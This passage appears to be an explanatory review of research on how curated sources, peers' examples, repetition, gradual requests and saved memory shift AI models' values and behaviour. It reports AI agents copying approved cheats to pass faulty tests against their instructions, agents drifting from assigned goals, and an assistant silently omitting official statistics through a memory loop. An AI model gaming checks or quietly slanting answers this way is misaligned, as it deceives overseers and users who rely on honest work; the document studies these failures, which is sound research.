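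The model's choices are imperfect evidence of its values. In one task, the model works at a border checkpoint and has to approve or deny entry to a French business traveller whose documents are missing. If it denied entry, a second model acting as judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an official with no opinion on immigration would probably do the same. To detect the value drift that matters in the campaign group's case, an experimenter would need kinds of tasks that Geng's team didn't test, such as asking the model for a fair summary of a critic's argument or for help leaving the group.

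They also measured every shift straight after the reading or conversation, and left open how long shifts last and whether later reading could reverse them. The experiment can't show whether a model adopted new values or only went along with the text, a distinction that researchers drew between conversion and compliance in prisoners of war. A model with 80,000 words of Burke still in its context may be answering in the spirit of the document it has just had to summarise.

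### When everyone nearby breaks the rule

A curated source can also control which other agents an assistant encounters, and so what it sees them do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with 20,111 agents, meaning models that carry out tasks using tools. The study examined reward hacking, which is cheating to pass an automated check. Each agent had a programming task with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and report the problem if they couldn't finish honestly. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

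When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each member's last submission and whether it was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, 44% cheated when the file contained no accepted cheats, 96% when it contained one, and 100% when it contained three. For GPT-4.1, an older model, the rates were 9%, 86% and 94%.

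The model's weights and its instructions against cheating stayed the same throughout. The agents had only learned what their group did and what it approved of. Approval mattered. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a note to the file saying that auditors had later overturned the decision. Even a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, with no teammate's work to copy. Even when an AI reviewer rejected the cheats, 34% of the agents that saw one copied it.

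Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may have treated the accepted cheat as permission, and they often mentioned its acceptance in their written reasoning. Or they may have copied it as a method that worked when every honest solution failed. Only the first explanation closely resembles adopting a group's values, and both probably contributed. The labels had an effect, which suggests permission, but agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests they were looking for a method. Even if agents did treat the cheat as permission, they might have changed only their reading of the rules and still care about honesty as much as before.

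Seeing an accepted cheat influenced agents mostly within the same conversation. Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty team file. When the conversation continued, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In another experiment, cheating spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, reaching 30% of them on the first problem. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

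Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So language models do not inevitably follow the group, and training may be able to remove the tendency. This result is a poor basis for ranking developers, though, since another team, cited by Vaid, found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

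### Can one opposing voice undo the shift?

One-sided reading is a common concern in practice because many assistants look up documents before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for relevant passages and puts them into the context alongside the user's question. Developers want a model to follow these passages faithfully, since this reduces invented facts, but *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that the more faithfully it follows them, the more of their slant it passes on. Someone who controls the collection may therefore be able to control the stance of the answers on a disputed subject without adding anything false. If one-sided reading does influence a model, the obvious remedy is to add material from the other side.

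Hearing sources contradict each other does help some models. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, relying entirely on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any of them might. Because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports. Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the scout lied more often, while Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

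Neither kind of model could use this defence in the campaign group's office, because an assistant with one source has nothing to compare it with. The agent could catch the liar only because other scouts covered the same ground. A source that filters is also harder to catch than one that lies, because its reports are true and an honest second source would add to them without contradicting them.

A group of agents can choose wrongly even when its members together hold all the facts they need. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and facts that only individual members held favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent given all the facts was right almost every time. This suggests that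 an opposing document would help more in the assistant's own context than if only one member of a group had it and the others outvoted that member.

Vaid's experiments come closest to testing whether a lone dissenter can counter a bad example. When submissions had no labels, a chat message in which an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. The number of agents on each side also mattered. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after a second. But an honest agent's note explaining why it had stopped made almost no difference when it was placed in the shared file instead of the chat (78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without the note).

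The warning also lost most of its effect once the group had approved the cheat. After the same message, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when the file marked it as accepted. A critic's article might have just as little effect on the campaign group's assistant if the assistant read it only after months of seeing the group approve the conduct the critic objects to.

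## Does repeating a claim make a model more likely to accept it?

A year of one group's publications will repeat the same few claims many times. People tend to believe a claim more once they have met it before, even without any further reason to, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977, when they asked college students to judge 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were true (lithium is the lightest metal) and others false (the capybara is the largest marsupial). Some appeared in every session, and others only once. According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), the students rated the repeated statements as truer each time, and the increase was as large for false statements as for true ones.

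The usual explanation is that familiar sentences take less effort to process, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth because they have learned that easy statements are often true. Statements in an easy-to-read font get a similar boost. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and asked about them a week later. Belief kept rising with more repetitions, but the second encounter added more than any later one. But in an earlier experiment they describe, readers met one claim about microcredit up to seven times in a newspaper interview, and some of the gain in belief disappeared because they sensed an attempt to persuade them.

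Repeating a claim has a small but reliable effect on whether people believe it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies of about 31,000 people and put the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for an apparent shortage of small studies with weak results. An earlier meta-analysis of 51 studies had found between 0.39 and 0.53, depending on the method. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) still found the effect after a month. But in the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, it shrank to 0.10 when people had judged a statement's truth the first time they saw it, and it reversed when the statement had been marked as false. Much of the effect seems to depend on people not asking whether a statement is true when they read it.

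### Showing a model the same statement again

A language model has no obvious counterpart to a feeling of ease, although repeated text does become easier for it to predict. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the first test, which used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers had 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants rate 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or cheerfulness, and then rate another 32, half of which they had already seen. GPT-3 had no memory between requests, so the researchers included its earlier ratings in the second request. On a six-point scale, people rated the statements they had already seen 0.26 points higher for truth, and GPT-3 rated them 0.54 points higher. Repetition did not raise the other ratings. For both people and GPT-3, the effect disappeared if the first rating had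 also been about truth.

Newer models do not all behave this way. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested four small models with the same 100 statements. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five news feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other fifteen posts appeared once. In the same session, the model then rated the repeated statement and three unseen ones from 1 to 7. The researchers collected 336,000 ratings and looked for two patterns. In an illusory truth effect, repetition mainly raises ratings of truth. In a mere exposure effect, it raises ratings of every kind. The table gives the difference in ratings between repeated and unseen statements.

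| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues interpret Gemma's results as an illusory truth effect and Qwen's as mere exposure. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell, and GPT-5-nano rated repeated statements no truer and a little less interesting. The effect in Gemma was only partly specific to truth, since its other three ratings also rose, by an average of 0.46.

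It is hard to say how much of this is persuasion. A model told to play a social media user may be portraying someone who falls for repetition. The study also compared five exposures with none, so a single exposure might have produced the whole effect. Testing whether repetition itself persuades a model requires comparing many exposures with one.

### Why ten copies are worth one report

Copies of a report shouldn't persuade a careful reader any further. In the earlier example of filtered evidence, each independent report doubled the odds, so ten raised them from even to 1,024 to 1. If nine of the ten are reprints of the first, the calculation becomes:

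$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{original} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{original} \mid \text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{nine reprints} \mid \text{original, true})}{P(\text{nine reprints} \mid \text{original, false})}$$

The first fraction is 2. If the newspapers reprint whatever the agency sends them, they are equally likely to reprint the claim whether it is true or false, so the second fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1. The reprints would add evidence only if the editors had checked the story first.

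Many reports are only partly independent, such as three articles by different members who all heard the same speech. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports are equivalent to when each is right 65% of the time. They are equivalent to three if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 if the correlation is 0.6, and one if the reports always err together.

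Shao and colleagues then gave models 2,976 puzzles of this kind, each with six reports from two sources. They told the models how reliable the reports were, which ones shared a source and how closely their errors were linked. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability nearly every time. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three reports that always err together as about 2.9 independent reports instead of one. GPT-6 Luna's answers stayed too close to the starting odds. The researchers ran Opus and Sol with step-by-step reasoning on and the other two with it off, so the gap may be due as much to that setting as to the models.

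Telling Haiku to use only each source's first report almost eliminated its error when the reports always erred together. The same instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because they followed it and ignored good evidence.

### Do models notice copies for themselves?

The campaign group's assistant would get no such explanation with its reading. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested a situation closer to this one. In a sample of 200,000 news articles, 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet, so any model that reads the news will encounter many copies. The paper then showed four models false claims about invented people, written as short reports from invented outlets. The models could not check these claims against anything they had already learned. The table shows how often each model accepted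 the claims as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models clearly treated copies of a claim as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference for them. Flash accepted almost every claim it read once, so repetition could add little. Pro accepted more claims after three copies than after one report, though that difference could be chance. It accepted every claim that arrived in three different wordings.

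Metales and colleagues conclude that Pro took the note as a warning, so its response probably doesn't reflect good judgement. A model counting sources would have treated three copies as one report and accepted about 64% of the claims. Pro accepted none, and it also rejected true claims that carried the note.

The number of apparent sources mattered as well as the number of copies. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, and 71% when they came from three outlets. For phi4 the figures were 62% and 90%. This effect resembles the pressure that Schein described in Chinese prison cells. These models would treat a group whose members each write their own leaflets as many sources. The small models also accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three.

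Other experiments from 2026 mostly found the same weakness. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave models conflicting information from a civil registry and a social media user, and found that repeating the user's version could reverse a model's preference for the registry. Telling models to consider credibility and repetition reduced this bias but didn't remove it. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested how many documents it takes to overturn a model's answer. Distinct documents worked better when there were only one or two, but paraphrases of a single document worked better when there were more. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) found that models gave too much weight to several reports of one medical trial, even though they could recognise that the reports shared a trial. The study tested recognition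 and weighing in separate sessions, though, so a model that had just recognised the link might have weighed the reports better.

These results suggest that the best models of late 2026 can discount copies when someone tells them where each report came from. There is much less evidence that they do so without being told, because most tests of that used older or smaller models.

### Repetition in training

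Copies of a claim in training data can change a model's weights, so their effect can last beyond the session. Dennis and colleagues built a nightly training process that is designed to produce such copies.

Metales and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition in training. They fine-tuned a small model on a simulated month of news in which each lie about an invented person appeared in one report and ten copies of it. A version that trained on every report learned 86% of these lies, and a version that accepted each claim only the first time it was reported learned 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that repetition adds little when a model already learns whatever it reads.

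However, the model trained repeatedly even on a claim that arrived once, because the training procedure passed over each batch of reports more than once and later replayed claims the model had already accepted. The comparison therefore wasn't really between eleven exposures and one. The test of learning was also narrow. It checked whether the model completed a sentence about someone's birthplace with the planted city, which a model could do without using the "fact" anywhere else.

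The proportion of false material may matter more than the number of copies. Metales and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Churina and colleagues further trained Qwen models on text with a growing share of false claims. The models' answers flipped much more often as the share rose. For an assistant that learns only from the campaign group, rather than from everyone, the share could be close to 100%.

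A developer can also screen claims before a model trains on them. In another test by Metales and colleagues, phi4 screened the claims and accepted 67% of lies that arrived as a report and its reworded copies. It accepted only 14% when a program first grouped the copies by the names and numbers they shared and showed phi4 one from each group. The program made almost no difference when two sources had agreed on a lie and written it up separately. Phi4 accepted 62% of those lies without the program and 61% with it. The members' leaflets could well get past the program in the same way, because people who share a view can repeat it without copying one another.

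### From facts to values

Nearly all of this research concerns factual claims, and much of it concerns trivia. In people, the effect seems to extend beyond factual claims. Ye and colleagues put it at 0.31 for statements that nobody can verify, but that estimate rests on only twelve results, and the category includes meaningless sentences as well as opinions. Bouleimen and colleagues cite a review which found that repetition makes an unethical act seem less unethical. *True and Moral by Repetition* presents the hypothesis that people also condemn a stereotype less after repeated exposure to it. Existing commitments don't fully protect people either, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports.

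For language models, importance ratings come closest to a test of values, since value drift includes changes in what a model treats as important. Repetition raised these ratings by 1.18 points in Qwen and 0.61 in Gemma. Mere exposure may therefore be a greater concern for values than the illusory truth effect. An assistant that read about the leadership's grievances every day might come to treat them as important without believing anything false. But these two small models were rating trivia within one session, and GPT-5-nano showed no change.

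Repetition may also affect some values more than others. The models accepted the false claims about invented people so readily because they knew nothing that contradicted them. When a false claim contradicted a fact the model knew, three copies raised acceptance only from 7% to 24% for phi4 and from 6% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If values behave similarly, a general commitment that training has reinforced many times, such as honesty, would be hard to change through repetition. Views on local questions that training never covered, such as whether a branch treasurer who resigned in protest deserves a fair hearing, would be easier to change.

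The rule that copies of a claim add no evidence also applies less well to values than to facts. If thirty members tell the assistant that loyalty matters more than open debate, they give it no new reason to think so, but they do give it good evidence of what they want. A developer who trains an assistant to serve its users wants it to notice that preference. But the assistant would be wrong to treat the preference as a reason to deny a fair answer to a member who disagrees. None of these experiments tested whether repetition leads a model to make that mistake.

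## Do small steps in a conversation add up to a large change?

If the campaign group wanted its assistant to discourage members from leaving, it would probably work up to that request. It might ask for a flattering summary of the leader's speech, then a version without the hecklers, then a sharp reply to a critic, and only months later for help talking someone out of resigning. Each request would differ only a little from the one before. If incremental commitment works, agreeing to the early requests makes the assistant more likely to agree to the last one. The evidence for this effect in people is weaker than the effect's fame suggests.

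### Small favours and larger ones

In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. People who had already agreed to display a small sign said yes far more often than people who had received no earlier request. Later meta-analyses of this "foot-in-the-door effect" found that it was much smaller on average than the first experiment suggested.

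Whether a first act of support leads to a second also depends heavily on the circumstances. According to *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, people need to feel free to refuse the first request and have no reason to agree except goodwill. The size of the requests, the worthiness of the cause and the delay between requests matter too. Even then, some studies have not found this effect.

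A first step can also make the next one less likely. In moral licensing, people who have just done something good feel freer to behave worse. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* reviews four meta-analyses. In the first, the effect was 0.31 standard deviations. In a later one that corrected for unpublished results, it was −0.05 or 0.18, depending on the correction method, and in the most recent it was 0.11. So one small favour doesn't reliably predict what a person will do next.

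### Writing against one's own view

Researchers have also studied whether people come to believe what someone has persuaded them to say. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had Stanford students do a very dull task, then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next student it was fun. The students who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with their actions. Students paid $20 had a good reason for lying, but those paid $1 did not, and could reduce their discomfort by deciding that the task had been fairly enjoyable.

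Later experimenters varied choice instead of money. They asked students to write an essay supporting a policy the students opposed, stressing to some that they could refuse and simply assigning the essay to others. If the theory is right, people who feel they chose to write the essay should shift their own views further towards its position.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. They based their design on a 1983 experiment that had only ten people in each group and reported a huge effect of 2.4 standard deviations. In the replication, giving people a choice about whether to write an essay against their own view made no significant difference to their attitudes. But people who wrote that essay ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote about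 something neutral. A commentary on the replication, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, looks for better evidence in military conscription and fraternity hazing, where people commit themselves to much more than an essay.

An assistant spends much of its time writing what other people want said, so the effect of writing the essay matters here even if choice does not. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran the essay experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against the Russian president Vladimir Putin, or a neutral one about a statistical curve. The researchers then told it they were moving on to an unrelated task, asked for its true perceptions rather than an answer based on the essay, and had it rate Putin on four questions. In half of the 900 runs in a second study, they ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half,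 they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful. The table shows how far its ratings moved, in standard deviations, compared with the neutral essay.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 2.01 more favourable | 2.75 more favourable |
| Against Putin | 1.37 less favourable | 1.83 less favourable |

Lehr and colleagues point out that these effects, measured in standard deviations, are far larger than in people. But the standard deviation here is the spread between runs of a single model, which is probably much narrower than the spread of opinion among people. So a modest change in the ratings could look enormous.

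A simpler explanation is that favourable text about Putin in the context makes the model more likely to produce similar text. The researchers accept that this may explain part of the result, but argue that it can't explain why choice made a difference. They also had another model rate the essays, and differences in quality didn't account for the effect. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that works like a human sense of self, but don't claim it is conscious.

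Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) disagreed in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They argued that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme and unintuitive ways, so an effect of the word "choose" does not require a self. They also found that an essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. If so, the model was responding to what it had read, much like the models that Geng's team gave political books to read. In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues said they had only ever claimed mimicry, and offered new data against the finding about authorship.

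The failed replication makes the effect of choice in GPT-4o seem even stranger, because the model clearly showed a pattern that thousands of people did not. It may have learned this pattern from decades of textbooks in its training data that describe how people are supposed to behave in this experiment.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, compared how strongly models committed to positions attributed to themselves, to the user and to another AI. No model committed more to the user's position than to its own. This makes it unlikely that the models were simply deferring to the user, but it doesn't show that they give a position extra weight because they stated it earlier.

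The same study casts some doubt on the value of asking for a little at a time. It took 17 factual questions that the models already answered correctly and presented arguments for positions one to six steps away from the correct answer. For three of the four models, the distance made no significant difference, and the average change in their probabilities stayed within 7 percentage points even for the nearest positions. However, models may hold values less firmly than facts, and the study presented each argument on its own rather than after a smaller concession.

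### Continuing from a bad record

An agent that works alone for a long time may take hundreds of steps, and its context keeps a record of them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used a simulated investment firm to study goal drift, which is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. They gave a model standing instructions, for example to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then sent it emails and news articles that pressed it to pursue profit, without ordering it to switch. Once it switched, they sent it articles praising the new strategy. The most effective messages appealed to the model's training to be helpful, for example by saying that higher returns would rescue a pension fund.

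All four models drifted to some extent, but much less when the instructions stressed that the assigned goal was the only one. In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. After only 16 rounds of trading, GPT-4o mini often failed to switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly even after 64 rounds, when the record exceeded 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Agents that drifted were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

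A long record might cause drift because it pushes the original instructions further back. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the period of profit-seeking with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply in most cases, so length alone was not the main cause. They then kept the messages the agent had received but replaced its past replies with random strings. The more of these random replies the record contained, the worse the agent did when it had to start trading properly. The researchers concluded that agents drift mostly by copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though they call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

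An AI agent can copy earlier text in a conversation without being committed to it in the human sense. A person who has signed a petition may feel obliged to stay consistent, but an agent that continues a run of gibberish has no position to be consistent with. The result could still be similar, because a record of small concessions would make further concessions more likely.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulated firm to test newer models, and measured drift at each step as:

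$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{money in the right shares} - \text{money in the wrong shares}}{\text{total budget}}$$

An agent scores 0 if its whole budget is in the right shares and 1 if it is all in the wrong ones. An agent with 30% in the wrong shares and the rest in the right ones scores 0.3.

Under the original pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then gave each model a record of GPT-4o-mini drifting over 30 steps and had it continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before acting usually identified the right goal but pursued it badly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. The pressure was the same in both tests, so the difference in results came from the record of past actions.

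The models may have failed partly because they were confused about what the job required. GPT-5-mini also struggled to recover when the instructions didn't explicitly say to use the whole budget, including the money already in shares. In the longest test with a change of goal, most models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought, as a human manager might after inheriting a bad portfolio.

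A further test came closer to testing commitment because it used each model's own record. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its standing instructions to make cutting emissions the goal, without sending a message to announce the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. It is unclear whether the models that kept seeking profit had noticed the new goal.

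The effect of the record also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the agent decided the order of patients in a hospital emergency department. Its assigned goal was to put insured patients first, but it was under pressure to treat the sickest first. After taking over a record that had drifted from the assigned goal, nearly all the newer models went back to putting insured patients first.

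That was a success by the study's measure, but it shows why goal drift and value drift are different. An agent that ignored its instructions and treated the sickest patients first would score badly for drift, though many people would think it had better values. These experiments measure how faithfully a model follows whoever wrote its instructions. In the campaign group's office, the group writes them, so a model with no goal drift would fully serve the group's goals.

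### Does each turn build on the last?

If small steps add up, a model's position at any point in a conversation should depend on how far it has already moved. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked inside three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) for persona drift, which is movement away from the character a model learned in training.

The researchers first had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for each character, then compared the average across all characters with the model's activations when it answered as the ordinary assistant. The difference defines a line they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position on this line shows how closely its internal state resembles that of the ordinary assistant.

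Other AI models then played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant's end of the line when helping with code or writing. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Typical triggers were demands that the model reflect on its own nature, requests to write in a particular voice, and users revealing distress.

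Models further from the assistant's end were more likely to answer harmful questions (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). But distance alone doesn't show what a model values. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

To find out what caused the movement, Lu and colleagues tried to predict it from the user's latest message alone. The message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the line, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. These figures count against a simple ratchet, in which each message pushes the model a little further from wherever it already is:

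$$\text{new position} = \text{old position} + \text{push from the latest message}$$

Lu and colleagues found that the latest message predicted the model's position well but the change in its position badly. A ratchet should produce the opposite pattern, so this suggests that the model largely took up a new position in response to each message. One of their examples supports this. They told Qwen to play a broker who dealt in inside information, and it gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, it moved back towards the assistant's end of the line, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

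However, the researchers point out that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. Someone who gets an encouraging answer may ask for something bolder, so the latest message can carry the effect of everything before it. In one of their conversations, a simulated user kept insisting that Qwen was conscious. The model hedged at first, but by the time the user mentioned that relatives were worried, it was calling the user a pioneer. The user's own escalation could explain this change, even if the model had not built up any commitment.

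For the campaign group, small steps could therefore add up in the exchange between the members and the assistant, even if they don't add up inside the model. Lu and colleagues did not report the effect of the same final message after an equally long but harmless conversation, a comparison that would help to separate these two possibilities. They also used simulated users and tested no frontier or reasoning models. Their line measures distance from the usual assistant, so it could miss a model that adopted the group's values while remaining calm, helpful and businesslike.

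### Why drift might level off

A model can keep moving in the same direction without ever moving far. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far smaller models moved from GPT-4.1, which they used as a standard of sticking to the task. At each turn, they compared the two models' probabilities for the next word. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a chattier tone and personal anecdotes. In another, it played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard.

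In both tasks, the gap fluctuated around a fairly steady level rather than growing without limit. When the researchers repeated the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer task, the average gap fell by 6% to 12%. They describe drift as a balance between forces that push a model off course and forces that pull it back.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how such a balance works. Let x be 0 when an assistant has its trained values and 1 when it has fully adopted the source's values. At each step, the source closes a fraction *a* of the remaining distance to its own values, and an anchor, meaning anything that pulls the model back towards its trained values, undoes a fraction *b* of the drift so far:

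$$x' = x + a(1 - x) - bx$$

Drift stops when the two effects cancel out, at *x* = *a* / (*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.06, *x* settles at 0.25. Without an anchor, *b* is 0 and *x* keeps climbing towards 1.

| Steps | x with an anchor (b = 0.06) | x without an anchor (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

After ten steps the two cases look much alike, although they end up far apart. If drift were this slow, an experiment of eight or fifteen turns could easily fail to distinguish them. Once the source stops, the remaining drift halves about every 11 steps with the anchor, but without it the assistant stays where it is. Drift that levels off can still be large. If *b* were 0.005 instead of 0.06, x would settle at 0.8.

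To test for a pull back towards the steady level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in the gap from one turn to the next against its current size. A negative slope means that large gaps tend to shrink. Without reminders, the slopes were −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −1.43 for Llama 3.1 8B.

These slopes are weaker evidence of a pull than they seem. If the gap at each turn were random and unrelated to the one before, an unusually large gap would usually be followed by a more average one, and the slope would be about −1. In the invented example, where drift does build up, the slope is only −0.08. The fits therefore suggest that drift did not build up from turn to turn in this task, as Lu and colleagues also found, but they don't show that anything pulled it back.

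The evidence on reminders is also mixed. They lowered the estimated steady level for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6, but raised it for Llama 3.1 70B from 14.8 to 15.7. Eight turns are very few for estimating a long-run level. Dongre and colleagues also distinguish the drift they measured, in which a model loses track of its task, from drift in its values.

### Many small conversations

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) describes a simulation that tracked values across separate conversations. It used 1,238 artificial people based on respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. Each had a background, a communication style and a position on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival and security to concern with self-expression. They talked in pairs about subjects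 such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers, and each took part in about six conversations. After each conversation, the program saved a summary, including any change of view, and used it in later ones.

Few of the simulated people drifted. By the strict measure, which required a clear leaning towards the assigned values, 1.9% drifted when GPT-4o played them, 3.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% with the small model Gemma 4 E4B. These figures may be somewhat low, because the researchers compared each person's first two conversations with the whole history, including those two, which diluted any later change.

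Yet the population's overall mix of values ended up badly distorted. The share of people who combined traditional values with a concern for survival rose from 10.3% in the assigned profiles to 18.4% with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma. The share with moderate positions on both scales fell from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%, while some rare combinations became more common.

Most of the distortion probably appeared early rather than building up through many small shifts. More than half of the artificial people failed to express their assigned values clearly even in their first two conversations. The researchers measured the final distortion against the assigned profiles, so that measure included these early failures. The models seem to have played many of the characters wrongly from the start and then kept playing them in much the same way.

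The simulation also differs from the campaign group's office because it paired people at random across cultures, so each person heard a variety of views that might partly cancel out. A group whose members all push in the same direction could produce more drift, but Atif and colleagues did not test that.

The researchers found that the odds of a character misrepresenting its assigned values were three to five times as high when it was instructed to be persuasive. They suspect that trying to win an argument competes with staying in character. The campaign group would ask its assistant for persuasive speeches every week, and writing them could affect the values it expresses even if no member tried to change those values.

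## What happens when the assistant's memory carries the influence forward?

Closing a chat clears the group's arguments from the assistant's context, but any notes the application has saved about them come back in later sessions. Suppose a member drafting a speech on Monday asks the assistant to use only the group's own housing figures. The application saves the note "Prefers the group's own figures." On Thursday, the same member asks for a neutral briefing on housing. The application retrieves the note, the assistant leaves out the official statistics, and the member thanks it without noticing the omission. The application's summary of that chat then records that the member was again happy with the group's figures, although this time the assistant had chosen to use them.

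*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three points at which this loop can go wrong. False or malicious material can enter when the assistant takes in text, meanings can shift when it rewrites its memories, and a retrieved memory can mislead it or conflict with what it is now reading. Errors can last and accumulate when a system rewrites its own memory, whereas an error in a system that only looks things up in a fixed library affects a single retrieval. The paper is conceptual, and its example of a mild preference growing stronger as the assistant rewrites it is an illustration, but other researchers have measured parts of the loop.

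### Where a slant gets in

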